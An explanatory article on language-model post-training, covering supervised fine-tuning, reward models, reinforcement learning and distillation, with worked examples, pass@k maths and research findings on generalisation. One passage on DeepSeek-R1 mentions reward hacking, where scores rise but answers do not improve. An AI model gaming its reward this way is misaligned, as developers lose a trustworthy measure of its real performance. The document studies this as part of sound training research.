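# What supervised fine-tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning and distillation can and cannot fix in a language model

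## What post-training is and what data each stage learns from

Post-training is the training a language model receives after pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers use post-training to turn a system that continues text into one that follows instructions, declines some requests and works through long problems. In some stages the model learns to copy example answers, in others it writes its own answers and a program or a second model scores them, and in others it learns to match a stronger model's outputs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, that the source of a stage's training answers often matters more than the formula the stage optimises, because the source determines which of the model's mistakes come up in training.

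### A distribution over answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws one, and the drawn token joins the text from which the model predicts the next. The prompt together with the tokens written so far is the *state*. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

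$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the *policy*, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. The model therefore has many possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities that sum to one, and training moves probability from some of them to others.

Take an invented maths prompt with just four possible answers (a real model has astronomically many, but four keep the arithmetic visible):

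| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| A: wrong | 0.70 |
| B: right but terse | 0.25 |
| C: right and well explained | 0.049 |
| D: right, by a rare method | 0.001 |

A single sample is right 30% of the time. Someone who always takes the most probable answer gets A, and so is always wrong.

Now suppose a prompt asks for the ten-digit serial number of a particular machine, and no training document contains that number. A model that has learned only the format gives each correct digit a probability of one in ten, so it gives the whole number a probability of $10^{-10}$.

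D and the serial number are both improbable, but D turns up about once in a thousand samples, while the serial number needs some seven billion for an even chance of appearing once. Both have non-zero probability, as does nearly every string of tokens, so it is not very useful to ask whether a model "can" produce an answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a threshold $\epsilon$ and count only the pairs of state and next token that the model produces with at least that frequency. For complete answers, the same idea gives the *effective support*, the set of answers a model gives often enough for someone to find them in a feasible number of samples.

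Which answers training can reach depends on how many it samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with 16 sampled answers per question. With 16 samples, C has a 55% chance of appearing at least once and D has a 1.6% chance. With several thousand samples, D is likely to appear, but the serial number still is not. A training stage may raise a useful answer's probability above the threshold, which Zhao and colleagues call support expansion, or it may redistribute probability among answers already above the threshold, which they call policy reshaping. They acknowledge that one stage often does both.

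### What pre-training and mid-training leave to correct

Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say that this difference leads models to invent facts, produce toxic text or ignore the instruction. When a task called for an answer based only on a supplied text, GPT-3 added invented information 41% of the time. A model can do all of this and still predict web text well, because the web contains many confident errors and many questions followed only by more questions.

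Many developers now add a stage called *mid-training* before post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts, without losing general ones. The model usually still learns by next-token prediction, but the data becomes more specialised, with some general text kept in the mixture. Training on the specialised data alone is called continued pre-training.

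Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, tested what the mid-training mixture contributes. They pre-trained models on web text, introduced specialised data partway through, and then fine-tuned every model on the same small datasets. For their largest model, a 20% share of code in the mid-training data cut the loss on held-out Python code after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. A share of general instruction data left it at 2.174. Mid-training therefore helped when its data resembled the fine-tuning data, and made little difference otherwise. With a mathematical mixture, the model also kept more of its ability to predict ordinary web text after fine-tuning on maths problems. These models had between 70 million and one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the results are for prediction loss, which is only an indirect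 measure of whether a model can solve problems.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic puzzles. With total compute held equal, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest puzzles. This affects how to interpret any claim about post-training, because "base model" means the model as it stands before the stage under discussion, and two base models with the same architecture may have had quite different mid-training.

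### The stages and their data

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, called demonstrations. As in pre-training, the model learns to predict tokens, in this case those of the answer. In a common variant, developers sample several answers from a model and keep the best (*rejection sampling*), then run SFT on those.

A *reward model* is a separate model that learns from comparisons between answers to score any answer. Training it does not change the policy. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on the same kind of comparisons without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

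In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model samples complete answers, called rollouts, and a reward model or a *verifier* scores them. A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a known result or runs unit tests on it. The update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher model. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token.

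| Stage | Where the prompts come from | Who writes the answers | Learning signal | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Annotators, users' requests, existing datasets | People or another model | Every token of the demonstration | No |
| Rejection sampling, then SFT | Users' requests, problem sets | An earlier version of the model, with a filter | Every token of the surviving answers | No, but close |
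| Reward-model training | Users' requests, annotators | Usually the SFT model, several answers per prompt | Which answer a judge preferred | Not applicable |
| DPO, in its usual form | As for the reward model | Earlier or other models | Which answer a judge preferred | No |
| RL with a reward model | Prompts without answers | The current model | One score per answer | Yes |
| RL with a verifier | Problems with a known result or tests | The current model | Pass or fail | Yes |
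| Distillation on teacher answers | Any prompts the teacher handles well | The teacher | The teacher's tokens or probabilities | No |
| On-policy distillation | Prompts in the teacher's field | The current student | The teacher's probabilities at each token | Yes |

*On-policy* training uses answers sampled from the current model. *Off-policy* training uses answers from another source or an earlier version of the model. In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. DeepSeek's engineers generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, updating the model once on each batch. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since it generated the answers, but this is still much closer to on-policy training than using a dataset that somebody wrote months earlier.

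The last column matters because of *distribution shift*, which here means a change in the prompts, states or answer quality between one stage and the next, or between training and use. For example, hired labellers wrote OpenAI's first InstructGPT prompts because GPT-3 customers rarely typed plain instructions, but the prompts for the RL stage came only from customers.

Shifts in the states, meaning the text the model continues from, are easier to miss. During SFT the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own. If each token has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of departing from what the demonstrations cover, about 63% of thousand-token answers will contain at least one departure, and SFT did not train the model to continue from there.

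Answer quality also shifts during RL, so a reward model trained on the SFT model's answers must later score answers from a changed policy. Ouyang and colleagues collected some comparisons on the newer policy's answers, but most comparisons used answers from the supervised models.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the *KL divergence*. It depends on direction. With $p$ for the target and $q$ for the model,

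$$\text{forward: } \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward KL averages over the target's answers, reverse KL over the model's own. Suppose a prompt has two answers. The target gives each half the time, and the model gives them 99% and 1% of the time. The forward KL is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

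and the reverse KL is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

If the model's 1% shrinks towards zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the roles are reversed, so that the target gives 99% and 1% and the model splits evenly, the two values swap, to 0.64 for forward KL and 1.61 for reverse KL. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model that leaves out something the target contains, while reverse KL heavily penalizes one that often produces something the target almost never produces.

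Post-training uses both directions of KL divergence. nrehiew's blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* shows that the SFT loss on a fixed dataset equals the forward KL from the data to the model, plus a constant that training cannot change. On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL to the teacher. This KL is an average over the student's answers, so training has to sample from the student.

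### Counting right answers with pass@k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. On the four-answer prompt, pass@1 is 30% and pass@8 is 94%, though the model and its preference for the wrong answer A are the same in both cases.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the measure its standard form while testing Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with 100 samples each. To estimate such figures they drew $n = 200$ answers per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

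$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 200 samples and 2 correct, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is

$$1 - \frac{100 \times 99}{200 \times 199} \approx 75\%$$

Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@100 directly from the observed success rate, without the binomial formula, is biased. For an observed rate of 1%, this shortcut gives $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The bias is hard to see in a single example, so suppose the true success rate on a problem is exactly 1%, which makes the true pass@100 63%, and the 200-sample experiment is repeated many times. The binomial formula gives 0% for runs with no correct answers, 50% for runs with one, 75% for runs with two, and so on. These estimates average 63%, while the shortcut's estimates average about 55%.

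An unbiased estimate can still have high variance. On that problem, a single lucky sample raises the pass@100 estimate from 0% to 50%. The estimate needs many problems, or an $n$ well above $k$, to be stable. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds the condition that the $n$ samples be independent draws for the same prompt, and criticises evaluations that apply the formula to the number of test cases a single program passed.

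Sampling settings also affect pass@k. For one Codex model, the best *temperature* (a setting that controls how varied the samples are) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing two models at the same temperature may therefore favour one of them at large $k$. A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the $k$ samples, which a programmer with unit tests can do but most users cannot. Researchers disagree about what pass@k at large $k$ shows about a model's underlying ability.

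Wrong reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A verifier that checks only the final answer would accept this, and DeepSeek's accuracy reward for mathematics checked only that. Zhang and colleagues generated their puzzles from known chains of operations, so they could count an answer as correct only if every step and the final number matched. Few real benchmarks allow this check. On the four-answer prompt, B, C and D have correct reasoning and a correct final answer.

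### How the recipe changed

InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. For some 33,000 prompts labellers then ranked between four and nine model answers each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model minimised $-\ln\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ over these pairs, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are its scores for the preferred and the rejected answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function that turns a score gap into a probability. A gap of 1 predicts that a labeller takes the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Finally, on about 31,000 prompts without answers, an RL algorithm called PPO trained the policy to maximise

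$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the reverse KL to the SFT model, so a larger coefficient $\beta$ penalizes the policy more for moving away from that model. If RL has doubled the probability of answer C, the deduction for C is $\beta \ln 2$.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. The test prompts came from people already using InstructGPT-style models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but Ouyang and colleagues found similar results on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. RL lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, but mixing in some pre-training updates recovered most of the loss.

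*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes later recipes, including two open ones from 2024. Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. It used a reward model only as a filter and did no RL on fresh samples. Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiers.

In 2025 DeepSeek made RL the main stage of post-training. It trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pre-trained model, without SFT, and rewarded only correct results and correct format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 with SFT on a few thousand conversational demonstrations, then RL, then a second round of SFT, then more RL. The second SFT round used about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement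 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps and used reward models for human preference only in the last 400. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, longer exposure to them risked *reward hacking*, where scores rise but answers do not improve.

By 2026 several developers were training specialist models separately and combining them in a single student by on-policy distillation, instead of putting one model through every kind of RL. Lambert and Timbers credit *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) with the first clear version. They say the main reason for the change is that a single RL run on mathematics, code and agent tasks improves some abilities while weakening others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the company's earlier mixed RL stage with distillation from more than ten teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve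 teachers, and *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven, with verifier rewards switched off during distillation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only two, one for reasoning and agent work and one for helpfulness and safety. Some developers use other methods. Kimi K2.5 went from SFT to joint RL on text and images, and MAI-Thinking-1 combined its specialists by SFT on the specialists' written answers, followed by another round of RL.

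## Supervised fine-tuning: copying demonstrations

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical supervised fine-tuning run. They took 20,480 maths problems, had the model Qwen3-32B write several worked solutions to each, and kept only solutions with a correct final answer. They then trained a model on these demonstrations for eight passes in batches of 256, for a total of 640 updates.

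### The loss and what it leaves out

At each position in a demonstration, the model assigns some probability to the token that the demonstrator wrote. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over the answer and averaged over the dataset $D$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the token-level cross-entropy. The token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole answer, so the inner sum is just $\ln \pi(y \mid x)$. Now write $p(y)$ for how often the demonstrator gives answer $y$ to one particular prompt. The average loss on that prompt splits into two parts:

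$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln \pi(y) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \;-\; \sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

The first part is the forward KL from the demonstrator to the model. The second is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how varied the demonstrations are and doesn't depend on the model's weights. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the forward KL, and the loss is lowest when the model gives every answer exactly as often as the demonstrator does.

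On the four-answer maths prompt, suppose that every demonstration is C, the answer that is right and well explained. The loss is $-\ln 0.049$, about 3.0. To see what one update does, pretend that the model stores one adjustable score per answer and converts scores to probabilities with the usual softmax function. Gradient descent then raises C's score in proportion to $1 - 0.049$ and lowers each other score in proportion to that answer's current probability. With a step size of 1, the result is:

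| Answer | Before | After one update on C |
|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 0.700 | 0.519 |
| B: right but terse | 0.250 | 0.291 |
| C: right and well explained | 0.049 | 0.189 |
| D: right, by a rare method | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

The chance of a right answer has risen from 30% to 48%, and B has become more likely although nobody demonstrated it. A lost the most probability because it had the most, and the other answers gained what it lost. Each answer's probability would be the same if A had been right and B wrong, because the loss includes only C's probability. With enough further updates on C alone, the probabilities of B and D fall towards zero, even though both answers are right. A real network has no separate score for each answer, so training on C also changes the probability of any answer that resembles C, right or wrong.

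In the course notes *Q&A 3*, Lambert describes SFT on curated answers as the "all-positive" special case of the RL update. Unlike RL, plain SFT has no term that lowers the probability of samples that score below average. The two methods are most similar when the demonstrations are the model's own successful answers.

### What SFT fixes

SFT works well when a few examples can show the model what to do, such as using a particular layout, following an instruction instead of continuing the text, or putting the final result where a program can find it. RL can fail if the model doesn't already do these things. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that every run failed when RL was applied directly to Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on an arithmetic card game. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the verifier could not extract a result, so no answer could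 be rewarded. Chu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's success without SFT does not contradict this, since DeepSeek began from a different base model.

SFT can also make behaviour that is too rare for RL to find common enough to reinforce. If some demonstrations of answer D raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.05, its chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples rises from 1.6% to 56%, and RL can then reinforce it. This may take very little SFT. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that their base models almost never earned a reward on two puzzle tasks, and that ten SFT updates were enough to let RL begin.

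*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023) drew attention to the question of how little data SFT needs for this kind of repair. It fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a capable assistant. It explained the result with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it only which style and format to use with people.

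Interconnects' later essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training draws out and amplifies useful behaviour already latent in the base model, but that the change is far from superficial, because a model that learns to write out long reasoning also solves harder problems. The essay also gives the main counterargument, that post-training teaches specific skills. For example, models trained on the open maths dataset OpenMathInstruct 2 kept improving up to 14.3 million examples. The essay responds that most of the gain came early in that range, but acknowledges that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new to a model.

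Ren and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on reasoning traces from Countdown, a toy game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Countdown contains no competition mathematics, so the model must already have known the mathematics but lacked a way of working, such as checking a step or backing out of a dead end. When they instead trained it on real maths problems but cut the reasoning from the demonstrations, leaving only the final solutions, accuracy reached only 17.0%. These results fit the explanation that SFT elicits abilities the model already has much better than the explanation that it teaches format. They don't apply to facts missing from the base model, which SFT handles quite differently.

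### Can SFT only imitate?

People who describe supervised fine-tuning as copying demonstrations usually mean that the loss provides no information about answers that weren't demonstrated, that the training data contains no negative examples, and that the model learns to copy the demonstrator's mistakes.

The four-answer table shows that the loss gives no signal on undemonstrated answers. Training can still change how the model responds to prompts outside the demonstrations. Ren and colleagues' model, for example, changed on AIME problems although nobody had shown it an AIME solution. Without a signal on undemonstrated answers, the loss cannot control how the change spreads, so a developer has to measure it.

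The lack of negative examples matters more for repairs. If a model keeps giving answer A, a developer cannot add A to an SFT dataset labelled "wrong", because the loss would make A more likely. The developer can only demonstrate something else on the prompts where A appears. Copying wrong answers can still help, though. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final results to an SFT dataset, as if they were good demonstrations, and the model's general reasoning improved. They suggest that many of these solutions contain correct intermediate steps.

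*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on the score of a model that copies its demonstrators, mistakes included. If the model fits a group of demonstrators perfectly, and each is equally likely to answer any prompt, its distribution is the average of theirs. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores and cannot exceed the best one. This limit holds only if the model samples from that distribution unchanged. Lowering the sampling temperature can get around it by concentrating probability on the most likely answer, which acts like a majority vote.

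Suppose chess players in some position find the best move 40% of the time and play each of six blunders 10% of the time. A model that copies them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time, because that is the players' most common move.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models, with 50 million parameters, on human chess games from Lichess. They excluded players above a rating cutoff, and the training data contained only the moves and the result of each game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not beat its cutoff. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500-rated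 and 2000-rated players. The 1500 dataset was indeed less varied, at least in the positions common enough to measure.

So a student can beat its demonstrators when their errors are scattered. When they share an error, as with answer A on the four-answer prompt, a low temperature makes the student less accurate. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown that errors can be removed, but have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

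### Errors that compound over a long answer

If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance per token of departing from the demonstrations, only about 37% of its thousand-token answers will contain no departure ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). After the first departure, further mistakes become more likely, because the model is continuing a text unlike its training data.

The damage depends on whether the model can recover. In the worst case, everything after the first departure is worthless. If an answer then earns one point for each token before that departure, a 100-token answer loses about 5 points on average, and a 1,000-token answer loses about 368. Making the answer ten times as long makes the loss 75 times as large. The loss would grow tenfold if each departure lost only its own point.

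Ross and Bagnell proved the general version in 2010, for *behaviour cloning*, the name in robotics for supervised copying of an expert. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it, the learner's shortfall is at most of the order of

$$R \cdot H \cdot \varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step on the expert's own states. If every step can earn a point, then $R = H$ and the bound grows with the square of the length. Ross and Bagnell also found tasks with only three states where the shortfall really is that large.

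The classic remedy is *DAgger*, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. The bound becomes proportional to $\mu H$ instead, where $\mu$ is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, the shortfall grows only in proportion to length. Applying this to language models would require someone to supply the right next token partway through thousands of flawed answers. People cannot do that at scale, but a teacher model can, and on-policy distillation is built on the same idea.

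Foster and colleagues then showed that the quadratic growth is partly a product of the older analysis, which counted wrong actions one step at a time. With the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT loss, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the shortfall is no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose between. The length $H$ has gone. The proof looks at whole answers and asks how likely the learner and the expert are to differ anywhere in one. Until they first differ, both have produced the same text, so this chance is the same whichever of them is writing. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's own therefore adds no penalty.

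The $0.999^{1000}$ calculation is correct, but it assumes that the error rate per token stays fixed as answers get longer. Longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from, which could lower that rate. If it falls to 1 in 10,000 when answers grow to 10,000 tokens, the chance of an answer with no departure stays at 37%.

The result needs several conditions:

- The total reward must not grow with length, as with a single pass or fail for the whole answer. If every step earns reward, the shortfall grows linearly.
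- The same parameters must serve every step, which is true of the transformers behind current language models. Without this, a factor of $H$ comes back.
- The expert must be deterministic. With an expert who varies, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as demonstrations accumulate, and if every step also earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.
- The learner must be able to represent the expert exactly. The main theorems assume this, and the treatment of cases where it fails is less complete.

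The last two often don't hold for language models, because human writers vary and a small model may be unable to reproduce a large one. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, performance did not worsen with length on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. On text generation it was also largely independent of length, though the pattern was less clear. Compounding error is therefore a real risk for SFT on long answers, but long answers alone don't show that it is happening. A developer who suspects it can check whether the model is less accurate after its own first mistake than at the same point in a demonstration.

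### Does SFT memorise and RL generalise?

The best-known experiment against SFT comes from Chu and colleagues. In their card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. In their second task, the model navigated through real cities, training with compass directions and then having to use "left" and "right". They also tested visual changes, using red cards after training on black ones and new cities after training on New York.

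They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL. The table shows success rates in per cent, except for the two navigation tests with new direction words, where it shows the percentage of correct steps.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
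| Card game with images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game with images, red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

SFT lowered every score, while RL raised them all. RL's gains on the card game with new card values were small, though, and depended on how many rounds the model had to revise its answer using feedback from the verifier. It gained about 6 points with ten rounds and about half a point with one. RL also failed to fix a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT.

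The 1.3% is oddly low, since picking at random among the permitted words would surely do better. The model probably kept answering with compass directions. If so, it failed to follow the new instruction, and its navigation skill went untested.

Lin and colleagues tested that explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their trick was a fake environment in which the prompt renamed the four moves as numbers, but the program still accepted only the old words. A model that followed the prompt would fail. Their Qwen model, trained on bare answers, succeeded 93% of the time. Every training prompt had used the same four words, so the model had learned to disregard that part of the prompt. They then gave the moves new random names in every training example, and separately tried demonstrations that included reasoning. Success rates for the Qwen model on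 Sokoban were:

| Training | Training setting | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0 |

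Varied prompts fixed the failures on renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles. Demonstrations with reasoning helped with both, and combining the two methods beat RL. The diagnosis of the original failure is convincing, but the comparison with RL is less convincing. The reasoning demonstrations came from a model that had already gone through RL on the same task, and Lin and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the test variants. Their RL run was also weak for the Llama model, which reached only 43% on the Sokoban setting it trained on.

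Others have replied that the training schedule is responsible. When Ren and colleagues trained for a single pass over their maths dataset, they reproduced the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they trained for eight passes, several scores in other fields fell at first, then rose above the base model's. Repeating examples helped more than using a larger number of different ones. With 640 updates in both cases, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%.

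The data also had to be good. The same model's coding score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% when it was trained on NuminaMath, a dataset of lower-quality solutions. Weaker models trained on the good data mostly wrote longer answers without solving more problems. Safety also declined after training on long reasoning, even where other abilities improved.

Hou and colleagues also object that the usual comparison gives SFT less data than RL. SFT gets one answer per prompt, while RL in their set-up trained on eight sampled answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per prompt scored lower than RL. Training SFT on as many correct answers as RL had used, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. Training it on as many answers in total, about 138,000 including wrong ones, closed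 the rest. SFT on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

Part of that gap may come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, a model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt scored 1.1%. Even a model that had failed to generalise would get about 10% by guessing, so the scoring program probably could not find this model's answers.

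Some researchers still blame the objective. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues saw the same failure when the demonstrations contained errors, and concludes that data quality is not the cause. That rules out one explanation based on data, but the prompts were still identical throughout, so it does not rule out Lin and colleagues' explanation. The paper also draws on work by Wu and colleagues, who compared the SFT gradient with the RL one. The gradient of $-\ln\pi$ is $-\nabla\pi/\pi$, so SFT behaves like RL with a reward of $1/\pi$, which is very large for tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Multiplying each token's loss by its probability removes the $1/\pi$ factor. On one maths model, ordinary SFT lowered the AIME 2024 score from 6.68% to 2.48%, and the reweighted loss raised it to 8.56%. AIME has 30 problems in a year, so the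 highest and lowest of these scores differ by less than two problems.

RL also continues to outperform SFT in practice. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that it was consistently better at translating legal texts, and cites a medical study in which RL scored 8 points higher on unfamiliar questions. These results are compatible with the replies if RL's advantage comes largely from training on more answers, with more variety, that are closer to what the model would write anyway. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for models that handle images, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also tends to attribute the gap to unfavourable training conditions.

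The title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong as a general claim. SFT generalises when its prompts vary, its demonstrations include reasoning, and training runs long enough. But the demonstrations that let SFT match or beat RL came mostly from models already trained with RL, so these experiments do not show that a developer could have skipped RL.

### Answers from another model

Hou and colleagues also found that, with one answer per prompt, demonstrations from the RL-trained version of the same model gave better general reasoning than demonstrations from the stronger Qwen3-14B. In experiments from 2026, researchers isolated this effect by training models that were already good at mathematics on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat requests unrelated to reasoning. Scores for instruction following and for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, mostly held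 up, but scores on competition mathematics, which needs long reasoning, fell sharply for some pairs of student and teacher. Removing the few maths questions from the chat data made no difference.

Qwen models got worse even after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are, so imitating a weaker model does not fully explain the damage, though weak teachers did more of it on the whole. The improbability of the text for the student does not explain it alone either, since lists of numbers from the teacher were more improbable and did much less harm. General damage to the weights is also unlikely, because when the researchers mixed the student's own answers with the teacher's, each under its own label in the system prompt, the student got worse at mathematics only under the teacher's label.

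The researchers tentatively conclude that the student picks up the teacher's way of setting out an answer and then reasons badly in it. Qwen models usually lay out mathematics with headings and formulas, but they stopped after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Starting an answer with a passage from the original Qwen restored much of the performance. So did a small amount of further SFT on chat answers that the student had written before its performance fell, which again had no connection to the maths tests. Performance also fell less when the researchers trained Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off and tested them with it on, because the training had not covered the reasoning text.

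Off-policy data is not harmful in itself. The researchers had a model write answers in the voice of a pirate, then trained the same model on those answers without the pirate instruction. The model lost almost nothing except some marks for following style instructions. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they swapped their Qwen teacher for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because they started from base models, which had no practised reasoning style to lose.

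When the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, the repair fully restored the Qwen models but only partly restored a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. RL restored performance in some cases but not others. As a simple precaution, a developer who has to train on another model's answers can mix in the student's own answers to general prompts, or finish with a short round of training on them, and test long reasoning as well as multiple choice. The training data in these experiments was generic chat, so the results don't show whether a behaviour that someone had installed on purpose would survive the same repair.

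## New facts: which stage can teach them

A language model can get a factual question wrong because it never learned the fact, learned it but fails to produce it, or invents an answer instead of saying "I don't know". The wrong answer may look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A missing fact has to come from new text, either in training or in the prompt. Reinforcement learning can improve recall of facts the model has already stored. To stop invented answers, a developer has to make the demonstrations or the reward favor "I don't know" over a guess. Missing facts and invented answers usually occur together, and fixing either one removes the wrong answer.

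### How much information a reward carries

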